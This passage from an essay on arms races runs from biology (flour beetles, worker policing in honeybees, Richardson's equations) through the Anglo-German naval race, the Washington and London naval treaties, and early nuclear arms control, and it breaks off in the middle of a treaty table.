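Okada, Katsuki and colleagues (2021), in *Natural selection increases female fitness*, tested what happens when large weapons put males at greater risk. Male broad-horned flour beetles fight with enlarged mandibles, which females lack. The researchers kept nine populations for eight generations. They exposed the males to a predator, the assassin bug, in three populations, the females in another three, and neither sex in the last three. In a separate test, assassin bugs ate 45 of 70 males within half an hour. Males with larger mandibles were more likely to die, probably because they are less active runners.

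By the end, in the populations where the bugs had hunted males, the males had smaller mandibles than males in the other populations, and the females, which the bugs had never hunted, had more offspring. Hunting the females had no such effect on either sex.

The explanation is body shape. A male needs a big head and thorax to use big mandibles, which leaves him with a smaller abdomen. His daughters inherit the small abdomen, which has less room for eggs, but not the mandibles. Okada and colleagues mated the females with males from outside the experiment, so less aggressive partners can't explain the difference. Females even tend to prefer males with smaller mandibles, according to *On weapons allometry and the form of sexual selection*, though they don't always get to choose.

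This is close to a real version of Frank's thought experiment about the elk, and the result is better than he supposed, because the females gained as well. But the males from the hunted populations also fought less well. If only one male had smaller mandibles, he would have lost to his rivals, but the assassin bugs made large mandibles a liability for all the males at once.

### Helmets, houses and rank

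People also get into such races over small things. In Dawkins's example, a short spectator at a horse race stands up to see over a tall one. The person behind then has to stand too, and soon everyone is standing, with no better view than if they had all stayed seated.

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, a 1973 paper by the economist Thomas Schelling, opens with a more dangerous case. Most professional hockey players still refused to wear helmets after a Boston Bruins player suffered a severe head injury. Many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One said it was foolish to go without, but he did so because the others did, and nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. A player who takes off his helmet may gain a slight edge over those who keep theirs on, but once everyone has done so, nobody has the edge and all of them are still in danger.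 The National Hockey League required helmets for new players from 1979.

Robert Frank begins *The Darwin Economy* with these helmets and argues that much ordinary spending works the same way. Parents want their children to attend a good school, but a good school is largely one that is better than the others. In the United States, the better schools tend to be in places with expensive houses. A family can buy a house in a better district by working longer hours or taking a riskier job for higher pay. If every family does this, house prices rise and half the children still attend schools in the bottom half.

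Frank proposes a tax on consumption, with higher rates for people who spend more. The toy contest helps explain how this could work. A tax of 1 per unit of height doubles the cost of height, so the trees grow to 4.5 instead of 9. The total cost per tree is still 9, but half of that is now tax, which a government could return to the taxpayers or spend on something useful. If wood took more energy to grow, real trees would save nothing, because the extra energy would be used up rather than collected as tax.

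The main objection is that rivalry also produces things of lasting use. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that rich people who buy new luxuries pay for the experiments that later make those goods cheap enough for everyone. Some early buyers of cars and mobile phones probably wanted to show off, but their money helped pay for better and cheaper models. Antlers are different because a bull sheds them every year and grows the next set from scratch.

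This argument is strong for cars and phones, where spending leads to better designs. It is much weaker for houses in a good school district, because bidding up their price doesn't create more places at the best schools. Even where rivalry leads to useful inventions, some of the spending may be waste. The cutback test has to include the future inventions people would lose as well as what they would save today.

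### Races that enforcement has stopped

The hockey league could enforce its rule by keeping players without helmets off the ice. No such authority exists in a forest, but some animal societies have a form of enforcement.

Worker honeybees don't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. On the usual measure of relatedness, a worker is related to her own sons by 1/2 and to the queen's sons, her brothers, by 1/4, so she would pass on more of her genes by laying eggs herself. If many workers did so, they would have less time to feed the colony.

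If the queen has mated with *k* males who father equal shares of her daughters, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is 1/8 + 1/(4*k*). With one male, this is 3/8, which is more than her relatedness to a brother. But honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males, and with ten it is only 0.15. A worker then gains both by laying her own eggs and by destroying those of other workers.

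Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher tested this in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989). They put male eggs into colonies, some laid by workers and some by queens. After 24 hours, 61 percent of the queens' eggs remained but only 2 percent of the workers' eggs. Bees had removed the rest. In normal colonies, only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son.

Policing also discourages workers from laying eggs. In *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (2006), Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared the honeybee with nine species of wasps and found that fewer workers laid eggs in species where policing was more effective. Policing breaks down in rare "anarchistic" honeybee colonies, where workers lay many eggs that escape removal and most of the males are workers' sons.

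An older form of enforcement operates inside the body. Most animals carry two copies of each gene and put one into each egg or sperm, normally with an equal chance for each copy. A copy that got into more than half the sperm could spread even if it harmed the animal. In fruit flies, a set of genes called Segregation Distorter does this by disabling sperm that carry the other version, and a male that carries it passes it to at least 95 percent of his young.

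Such cheats are rare. The biologist Egbert Leigh explained why in 1971 by comparing the genes to a parliament. A distorting gene harms all the other genes in the animal, which gain nothing from its success, so selection favours any change elsewhere that suppresses it. The genome has far more places where such a change could arise than genes that benefit from the cheating.

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank put both cases into one theory in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (1995). In his model, each member of a group competes with an intensity *z* between 0 and 1. A member's success is (*z*/*z̄*)(1 − *z̄*), where *z̄* is the group's average intensity. The first factor is the member's share, and the second is the group's output, which competition reduces. At equilibrium, *z* equals 1 − *r*, where *r* is the relatedness between members.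 Competition therefore eliminates all of the group's potential output when members are unrelated and half of it when they are related by 1/2.

Frank then adds policing, which divides part of the output equally however hard each member competes. The larger that part is, the less a member gains by taking from the others, and the more its success depends on the group's total output. If policing reduces a member's share by a fraction *c*, it can begin to spread among relatives when *c* is less than 1 − *r*. Close relatives already compete less, so policing matters more when members are less closely related. If a similar rule divided 90 percent of the light equally among the ten toy trees, they would grow to only 0.9 and keep 9.1 each.

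During the Cold War, the zoologist Richard Alexander asked in *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987) whether arms races among living things offered any precedent for resolving the one between the nuclear powers. He found four outcomes that might look like resolutions. One or both sides may go extinct, one may win locally until another round begins, a balance of power may produce a standoff, or two rivals may ally against a third. Only extinction was permanent, and he found no precedent that people would accept.

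Policing and the fair division of genes have held competition down for millions of years, but they have done so inside groups that compete with other groups. A colony whose workers stop competing with each other can raise more young than one that wastes effort on internal competition, so enforcement within colonies makes them stronger rivals to each other. Alexander had used the fair division of genes in his own work on human societies, as Steven Frank recounts in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation* (2003). In people too, he saw that the most extreme altruism within groups tends to go with conflict between groups. A settlement among all the nuclear powers would have no outside rival to hold it together.

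He also thought that human arms races lacked the usual brakes. Predators, disease and hunger limit how much an animal can put into weapons, as the assassin bugs did for the flour beetles. People have reduced these dangers so much that their main remaining threat is other people. He added that natural selection does not act to prevent a species' extinction. People can at least foresee a disaster, and he hoped that citizens would come to see their own government's weapons as the greatest threat to their safety, which would be one partial brake.

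## The battleship race and the treaty that stopped it

Unlike trees and elk, states can negotiate. Britain and Germany failed to agree on a limit to their battleships before the First World War, but in 1922 five naval powers agreed on one that lasted nearly fifteen years.

### Britain and Germany

Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a battle fleet that could challenge Britain's. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Naval Office, wanted two large warships for every three British ones, according to *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015). Such a fleet would have a real chance in a defensive battle in the North Sea, and he thought Britain would then have to treat Germany as an equal. *Was the Anglo-German naval race a mirage* (Seligmann, 2016) gives the calculation behind the plan. If Germany had 60 battleships, Britain would need at least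 90 to be certain of winning, and Tirpitz didn't believe Britain could pay for or crew that many.

In February 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought. The ship had ten 12-inch guns, where earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines drove it at 21 knots instead of 18. *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* (Brose 2014) explains that it made all competing battleships obsolete. But Britain had more of the older battleships than anyone else, so Germany could now compete from a more equal start. Both navies began building the new battleships, called dreadnoughts, and battle cruisers, which had similar guns but less armour and more speed.

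In 1906 Germany planned to build three of these ships a year, and in 1908 it raised the number to four. By early 1909 many people in Britain believed Germany was secretly building even faster. The British naval attaché in Berlin had reported an extra battleship, but a shipyard in Danzig had only asked for its next contract early to avoid laying off workers. The British government, which had hoped to spend less on the navy, ordered eight large ships in a year and raised taxes to help pay for them.

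| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships built or under construction, 1904 | 39 | 24 |
| Dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or under construction, 1914 | 45 | 26 |
| Spending on the army, 1913 | £28.3 million | £78.3 million |
| Spending on the navy, 1913 | £48.8 million | £23.8 million |
| Navy's share of military spending, 1913 | 63% | 23% |

The 1914 ship counts come from Bönker and the other figures from Brose. Britain had 1.6 battleships for each German one in 1904 and 1.7 of the new ships for each German one in 1914, so ten years of building had barely changed the ratio. The cost was a heavy burden for Germany, which also had to pay for a huge army. According to Macmillan's *The Race to Arms*, defence took 45 percent of the German national budget in 1910, the largest share of any major power.

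The North Sea contest looks gratuitous by the cutback test, since Britain would have had the same relative lead over Germany if both had built half as many ships. But an equal cutback would have been riskier for Britain, which also relied on its navy to protect its empire and food imports.

### The talks of 1912

Both governments wanted to save money, and they discussed a limit several times. The best-known attempt came in February 1912, when the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin. Röhl (2014), in *Doomed to failure*, traces the initiative to the German shipping magnate Albert Ballin and the England-based financier Ernest Cassel.

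Britain wanted Germany to build fewer ships. Germany would slow its shipbuilding only if Britain promised to stay neutral in a war on the Continent. Britain refused, because if it stayed neutral, Germany might defeat France and Russia and dominate Europe. Britain was also already winning the naval race, so it had little reason to make such a large concession to end it.

Historians disagree about how firm the German demand was. *Anglo-german Relations Prior to the Great War*, a thesis on the Haldane mission, disputes the common view that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, never softened his demand for absolute neutrality. Germany at one point offered to exclude wars in which it was the aggressor from the neutrality pledge. But the British cabinet would offer only a weaker formula than neutrality, and in March Bethmann rejected it as worthless for his purpose.

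Tirpitz was another obstacle. He could block any agreement he disliked, and he was preparing to expand the fleet again while the talks went on. Mental Floss' *World War I Centennial* reports that he wanted to start three dreadnoughts a year instead of two. The Kaiser ordered a compromise, but even this shocked the British Admiralty when Haldane brought home a copy of the draft law.

Yet the race in battleships was nearly over. Russia was rebuilding its army after losing a war to Japan, and Germany needed money for its own army. German army spending rose by half between 1912 and 1913, while Brose finds that the shipbuilding budget fell 15 percent after 1911. *Britannia Victorious* (Seligmann, 2024) describes reports from the British naval attaché that supporters of a large German navy were losing influence, which the attaché attributed to Britain's evident determination to stay ahead. Bönker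 thinks Britain had won almost as soon as the race became open, although Tirpitz and his colleagues were slow to admit it. Germany slowed its shipbuilding without an agreement, largely because it was also in an arms race on land.

### Did the race help cause the war?

Some historians of the Royal Navy doubt that Britain was in an arms race with Germany, because they think British shipbuilding was not a response to Germany's. They argue that the Admiralty worried more about France and Russia, whose fast armoured cruisers could attack British trade, and used the public's fear of Germany to get money.

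Seligmann rejects this view. Japan had destroyed most of Russia's fleet by 1905, and by August 1914 Britain had ordered 32 dreadnought battleships, all of them for use against Germany in the North Sea. According to Bönker, other rivals shaped British planning until after 1906, but Germany had become a primary concern by 1908. The revisionists may therefore be right about the early years, but their case is weak for the years when Britain built most of its dreadnoughts.

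Historians also disagree about how much the naval race contributed to the war. Bönker argues that it did not cause the decision to fight in 1914, but left hostility and distrust and added to German leaders' fear of decline. Brose goes further and says that it helped draw Britain into the war. British leaders feared that if they stayed neutral, Germany would destroy the French fleet and become too strong to resist. Britain also seized two dreadnoughts its shipyards had just finished for Turkey, which helped turn Turkey towards Germany.

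Brose's evidence on Turkey is direct. His case about Britain is less convincing, because British leaders would have feared German control of western Europe even if both navies had been half the size.

The arms race on land is more clearly connected to the war. In June 1914 Russia adopted a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by 45 percent by 1917. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, expected the balance to turn against Germany and said of war that month, "the sooner, the better for us". Bethmann later admitted that the war had been preventive "in a way", because the generals believed they could avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later. An arms race can make war more likely when one side expects to fall behind and thinks it can still win now.

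### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who drove an ambulance in the First World War, tried to describe arms races mathematically. Let *x* and *y* be the amounts of arms that two countries have. In his model, they change over time as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The first equation gives the rate at which the first country adds arms. The country adds them faster when its rival has more (*ky*) and more slowly when its own arms are a heavy burden (*ax*). The last term, *g*, stands for grievances or ambitions that would make the country arm even against an unarmed rival. The second equation does the same for the other country.

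The race settles down if *ab* is greater than *kl*. To see why, suppose the second country permanently adds one unit of arms. The first eventually adds *k*/*a* units in response, and the second then adds *l*/*b* units for each of those. Each full round of responses is therefore *kl*/*ab* times as large as the one before, so the responses die away if this ratio is below 1 and keep growing if it is above 1.

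Suppose that *a* = *b* = 0.5, *k* = *l* = 0.3 and *g* = *h* = 2, with time in years. Each round is then 0.36 times the size of the last. If both countries have the same amount of arms, *x*, each adds to it at a rate of 0.3*x* − 0.5*x* + 2, or 2 − 0.2*x*. This rate falls to zero when *x* is 10, so both settle at 10. Starting from nothing, they reach 6.3 after five years and 8.6 after ten.

If each side reacts twice as strongly, so that *k* = *l* = 0.6, each round is 1.44 times the size of the last. Each side's arms now grow at a rate of 2 + 0.1*x*, which increases as they arm, so the buildup continues without limit. Each side's arms reach 34 after ten years and 128 after twenty.

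A single cutback only delays the buildup in the second case. If both countries have 40 units and scrap half of them, they are back to 40 in about four years. Removing the grievances doesn't stop the buildup either, because each country still adds 0.1*x* a year. But if goodwill replaces the grievances, so that *g* and *h* are both −2, the countries disarm if they have fewer than 20 units each and continue to race if they have more.

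Richardson tested the model on the military spending of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913. As the equations predict, the yearly increase in their combined spending grew almost in a straight line with the total. But five years of data give only four increases, so this is weak evidence. Spending on the four countries' armies alone also accelerated, though less smoothly. By Brose's figures, it hardly changed from 1909 to 1911, then rose by £21 million in 1912 and £44 million in 1913.

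Later tests of the model have had mixed results. Researchers have found some support for it in the rivalry between India and Pakistan, but studies of American and Soviet spending often found no clear pattern of each side responding to the other. The model also fits the end of the battleship race poorly. Germany cut its shipbuilding while Britain's fleet was still growing, and a two-country model leaves out the Russian army.

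*Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a time lag, varying hostility and the effects of propaganda to make Richardson's equations more realistic. A lag makes sense for battleships, which took years to build. The basic model is more useful for showing how a race could level off or keep escalating than for predicting a particular country's spending.

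### The Washington treaty

After the First World War the German fleet was gone, but the United States, Britain and Japan were starting to race one another. Japan planned a fleet that would include four battleships of 47,500 tons, more than twice the weight of HMS Dreadnought, with 18-inch guns. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all three countries stop building battleships and scrap many of those they had. Hughes had kept the plan secret, and according to the US Department of Defense's *United States Cryptologic History*, the head of the British delegation, Arthur Balfour, had to work out his country's policy while he sat waiting to reply.

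The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. It set limits on capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) and aircraft carriers (Foreign Office, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1924).

| | Capital ships kept at first | Eventual limit on capital ships (tons) | Limit on aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
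| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The three largest navies accepted a ratio of 5:5:3 in capital ships. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, which ruled out Japan's four giant ships. Without the limit on size, countries could have replaced their old ships with fewer but much more powerful ones.

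The treaty also banned countries from starting new capital ships for ten years from 12 November 1921, with a few exceptions. Britain could build two new ships, the United States could finish two it had already begun, and France and Italy could start some replacements from 1927. After the ten years, countries could replace a ship only when it was twenty years old.

After the treaty took effect, countries had six months to make most of the surplus ships unfit for war by removing the guns, ammunition and other essential equipment. They then had another year to sink them, break them up or convert them into targets. The United States sank the unfinished battleship Washington, which it had launched two months before the conference. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, a presentation from a publisher of naval wargames, puts the total for all five countries at more than 1.6 million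 tons of old and new ships.

In Richardson's runaway case, scrapping ships alone would have delayed the race by only a few years. The building ban stopped the countries from replacing the ships they had scrapped.

### Why the treaty was possible

Capital ships were easy to count because they took years to build in large shipyards, and a navy had little use for one it had to keep hidden. The treaty required each country to tell the others when it began a replacement ship and how big the ship would be. It did not provide for inspectors, but if a country began an extra battleship, its rivals would probably have had time to respond before the ship was ready. This made it safer for each country to keep to the limits. Weight was harder to check than numbers, and Italy and Japan later built cruisers well above their declared tonnage.

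Governments also wanted to spend less after the war. *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, from the National WWII Museum, describes Japanese moderates who feared that an arms race would overburden the economy. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, saw that limiting Japan's fleet would also limit America's. The United States could easily outbuild Japan if the race continued, so a 5:3 ratio was better for Japan than it looked.

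In return, the treaty also gave Japan an agreement that it, the United States and Britain would not build new bases or strengthen existing ones on many of their Pacific islands. The American promise covered the Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii. Without strong bases nearby, the larger American fleet would find it hard to fight in Japanese waters. In 1912 Germany had asked Britain to abandon possible allies in return for fewer German ships, but at Washington the countries mostly accepted limits on their own ships and bases in return for similar limits on the others.

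American codebreakers helped settle the details of the treaty. Herbert Yardley's bureau, the Black Chamber, deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months, according to the US Army's *Military Intelligence*. Japan wanted a ratio of 5:3.5 with the United States, but its telegrams revealed that it would accept 5:3. The American negotiators held out for 5:3 and got it.

The codebreaking may have mattered less than this suggests. The US Department of Defense history points out that Britain and the United States both wanted a 5:3 ratio and were in a strong position to get it, and that the New York Times had guessed how much Japan would concede. At most, the telegrams helped decide Japan's share, and they don't explain why all three countries were willing to stop building.

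### Cruisers and the end of the treaties

The treaty put few limits on smaller warships. Cruisers could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but countries could build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as they liked. Britain and Japan built many of these ships, especially cruisers, while the United States built few. By the later 1920s the actual balance among the British, American and Japanese navies was closer to 5:4:3.

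A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried and failed to limit cruisers. Britain would accept the 5:5:3 ratio for all warships, but only at a total so high that the American Congress would not pay to match it. The United States wanted Britain to accept a lower total that the Americans could afford. The two countries also disagreed about how many heavy cruisers, those with 8-inch guns, each should have. Japan insisted on 5:5:3.5 for the smaller ships.

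They tried again in London in 1930. This time British codebreakers had the advantage, because they could read the telegrams of all the other delegations. Two intercepted Japanese telegrams published by Aberystwyth University show that the Japanese were divided. The naval authorities in Tokyo demanded firmness, while the delegation later told the foreign minister that it was willing to compromise. The British negotiator Robert Craigie used such information to steer the Americans and Japanese towards a deal.

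The London treaty limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the three largest navies. The United States could have 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12. The United States also agreed to delay three of its cruisers, which gave Japan close to the 70 percent of American strength it wanted while the treaty lasted. Japan got equality in submarines. All five signatories agreed not to start replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, although France and Italy kept some rights left over from the earlier treaty, according to the text NavWeaps published as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. France and Italy stayed out of the new limits on smaller ships.

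Many Japanese naval officers regarded the deal as a humiliation. In November 1930 an ultranationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi, who had pushed it through, and Hamaguchi later died of his wounds. As the military gained power, Japan began to demand equality with the United States and Britain. It gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty and walked out of another conference in London in January 1936. Both treaties expired at the end of that year.

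The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty in 1936. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, with an exception to the gun limit if another signatory of the Washington treaty refused to join (copy at the National Library of New Zealand). Japan refused, so the gun limit returned to 16 inches, and in 1938 the three countries raised the size limit to 45,000 tons. By then Japan was building the Yamato, a ship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

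### Delayed or diverted?

The treaties mainly delayed the race. The United States and Japan began no battleships between 1922 and 1936, and Britain began only two. Some of the rivalry moved to cruisers, but a cruiser had to weigh less than a third as much as a new battleship, and the London treaty also limited cruiser fleets. Countries met in London partly because they feared the cost of replacing their battleships in the 1930s, and they would have had little reason to fear it if they had moved all their effort into other ships.

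The treaties were only partly responsible for the delay. Congress didn't pay for all the ships the treaties allowed, so the American programme might have shrunk anyway. The US Department of Defense history argues that the London treaty crippled British sea power in the long run, a disadvantage for a country that would soon be at war.

Diversion mattered most for aircraft carriers. The Washington treaty let each country convert into carriers two capital ships it would otherwise have scrapped. The United States and Japan each made two large carriers this way, and Japan's pair, Akagi and Kaga, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. In the war that followed, carriers replaced battleships as the most important warships. The treaty also limited carriers, but it could not prevent navies from learning how to use them.

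## Nuclear weapons, from the race for the bomb to arms control

The United States began building an atomic bomb during the Second World War because it feared that Germany would build one first. It then spent four decades in an arms race with the Soviet Union. The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, by the Federation of American Scientists' count, and is now roughly 12,000.

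### The race against Germany

Scientists in Berlin discovered in 1938 that a uranium nucleus can split and release energy. Several of the physicists who first urged Britain and the United States to work on a bomb were Jewish émigrés who feared what Hitler would do with one. The American programme, which Britain joined, became known as the Manhattan Project.

American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) quotes a memo from that June in which the physicist Arthur Compton warned that the Germans "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the Americans expected to have their own. Compton had no intelligence about German work, but he assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew and might have started sooner. At about the same time, the Germans were concluding that a bomb would take an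 immense effort and that nobody was likely to build one during the war. They continued small-scale research into reactors.

The Allies learned this gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy at a German scientific publisher, had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't treat this conclusion as final while there were definite reasons to doubt it. In February the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that America was probably in a race. By June he spoke of the race in the past tense. In November, American investigators following the advancing armies found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was far behind even on reactors. Their chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, later pointed out that this was eight months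 before the first American test (Quinn 2014, *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*).

The project didn't slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had joined it to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Retrospective*, an obituary by Holdren, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

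Rotblat later asked why the others had stayed. The most common reason he heard was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some colleagues thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed that most had no moral scruples about the work.

From 1942 onwards this was hardly an arms race, because only one side was racing. The Americans had good reason to start, given how little they knew and how terrible a German bomb would have been. But Groves's standard of proof was almost impossible to meet before Germany surrendered, so it could justify continuing whatever the evidence. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. That same month, Stalin launched a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. Unlike Germany, the Soviet Union was responding to what the Americans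 had built.

### The plans of 1946

For a few months the two governments discussed handing atomic energy over to an international body. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a panel led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority, produced the first detailed American plan in March 1946. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its main technical author. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the plan called for a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still have power stations, which the authority would license and supply with fuel. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

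Under the plan, only the authority could mine uranium, so any other mine would be a violation. The plan therefore did not rely mainly on inspectors, who would otherwise have had to work out whether each mine they found was for peaceful purposes. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would start with a large lead if the arrangement broke down.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch told the United Nations that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He kept much of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan but left most mining to private companies and added punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a very different plan.

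| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of uranium and other raw materials | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up in the last stage | Destroyed within three months |
| Checks | In place before the United States disarms | Considered after the ban takes effect |
| Violations | Swift punishment, with no veto | Punishment under each country's own laws, with the veto intact |

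Either order would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium and laboratories while the United States still had bombs and could withdraw. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, said the Soviets held only two cards, their uranium supplies and the state of their research. He said Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union wasn't building its own. The Americans had sent most of their army home and were relying on the bomb to deter a Soviet attack on western Europe.

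Inspection posed a related problem, because checks thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb. At Washington in 1922, countries could count each other's battleships without learning much that would help them attack.

The veto got more attention than it deserved. Wallace and Acheson both saw that if a great power broke the agreement, the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission.

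The Soviet Union showed a few signs of flexibility. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from November 1946 in which Stalin approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But his bomb programme was already under way, and a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The Americans did not consider concessions on the main points of their proposal either, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council.

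The United States and the Soviet Union probably could not have reached an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were too many obstacles for better diplomacy alone to overcome. Agreement might have required Stalin's death in 1945, or two rivals with roughly equal forces. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Stalin's unwillingness suggests a prisoner's dilemma, but his belief about Truman suggests a trust dilemma, so the remark doesn't establish which one they were in.

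American officials also underestimated how soon they would have a rival. Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and good uranium ore to build a bomb quickly. The Soviets tested one in August 1949, almost four years earlier than American experts expected, according to Houghton.

While the American monopoly lasted, some people in Britain and the United States wanted to use force to preserve it, much as Moltke had preferred war before Russia grew stronger. Even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known for his pacifism, wanted the United States to threaten war. But the public was tired of fighting, the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and its planners did not know where the Soviet atomic plants were. Both sides built more bombs instead, and their combined total rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

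### The missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour, and in the 1950s no country could stop one in flight. The Soviet Union first tested one successfully in August 1957 and used the same kind of rocket to launch the satellite Sputnik that October. In December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Politicians compared such forecasts with the number of missiles the United States planned to have and warned of a "missile gap", which John F. Kennedy made an issue in his 1960 campaign.

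| Source of estimate | Soviet ICBMs, mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Agreed estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Later findings | about 4 | 105–120 (October 1963) |

The 1960 forecasts come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and those of September 1961 from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. The October 1963 figure is also an American estimate, from a document the State Department published, but by then satellites were photographing the launch sites. Historians usually put the 1961 figure at about four, so the CIA's 1960 forecast was too high by a factor of more than thirty.

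The error came partly from Soviet secrecy. American intelligence could watch missile tests but couldn't search the vast areas where the Soviets might be putting missiles. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) explains that analysts would have preferred not to give numbers, but defence planners needed them. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was boasting about his missiles, and the analysts decided that a lack of firm evidence of launch sites did not mean there were none. Groves had reasoned the same way about Germany. In the spring of 1960 an interagency group found only one operational ICBM site, the test range at Tyuratam, but the higher estimates persisted into the next year. The Air Force, which would operate America's ICBMs, usually gave the highest figures.

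Photographs from the new Corona satellites helped to correct the error in 1961. The missile gap actually favoured the United States. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful but cumbersome, and the Soviets had apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better one.

The fear had some basis. The same September 1961 estimate put the Soviet Union's launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within range of America's allies in Europe. American estimates of these missiles had been roughly accurate all along.

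It is hard to say how much of the American buildup the mistake caused. Bird and Bird report in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. By 1967 it had 1,054 ICBMs and 41 submarines armed with nuclear missiles. The Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* blames the false belief in a gap for a destabilising buildup. But the Kennedy administration knew by the autumn of 1961 that the belief was false and still chose to build most of these missiles, so the error can explain only part of the buildup. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

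The buildup gave the Soviet Union a real gap to close. In 1962 Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, within range of the United States. He wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, but most historians think he also wanted a quick way to make up for his lack of ICBMs. The crisis brought the two countries close to nuclear war. The Soviets withdrew the missiles and went on to build so many ICBMs that by 1972 they had about 50% more than the United States.

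Racing also caused accidents. The United States kept some of its bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs on board so that a surprise missile attack couldn't destroy them all on the ground. One of these planes, a B-52, broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, on 24 January 1961, when the Soviet Union had almost no missiles that could have destroyed the plane's base. Three of the eight crew members died. The plane's two bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, fell to the ground. One came down by parachute and went through most of the steps needed to explode. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

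### Treaties that countries could check

The satellites that corrected the missile estimates also made arms control easier, because silos and missile submarines, like battleships, take a long time to build and are hard to hide from overhead cameras.

| Agreement | Main limit | How countries checked it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Fallout, sound waves and satellites | It has no end date |
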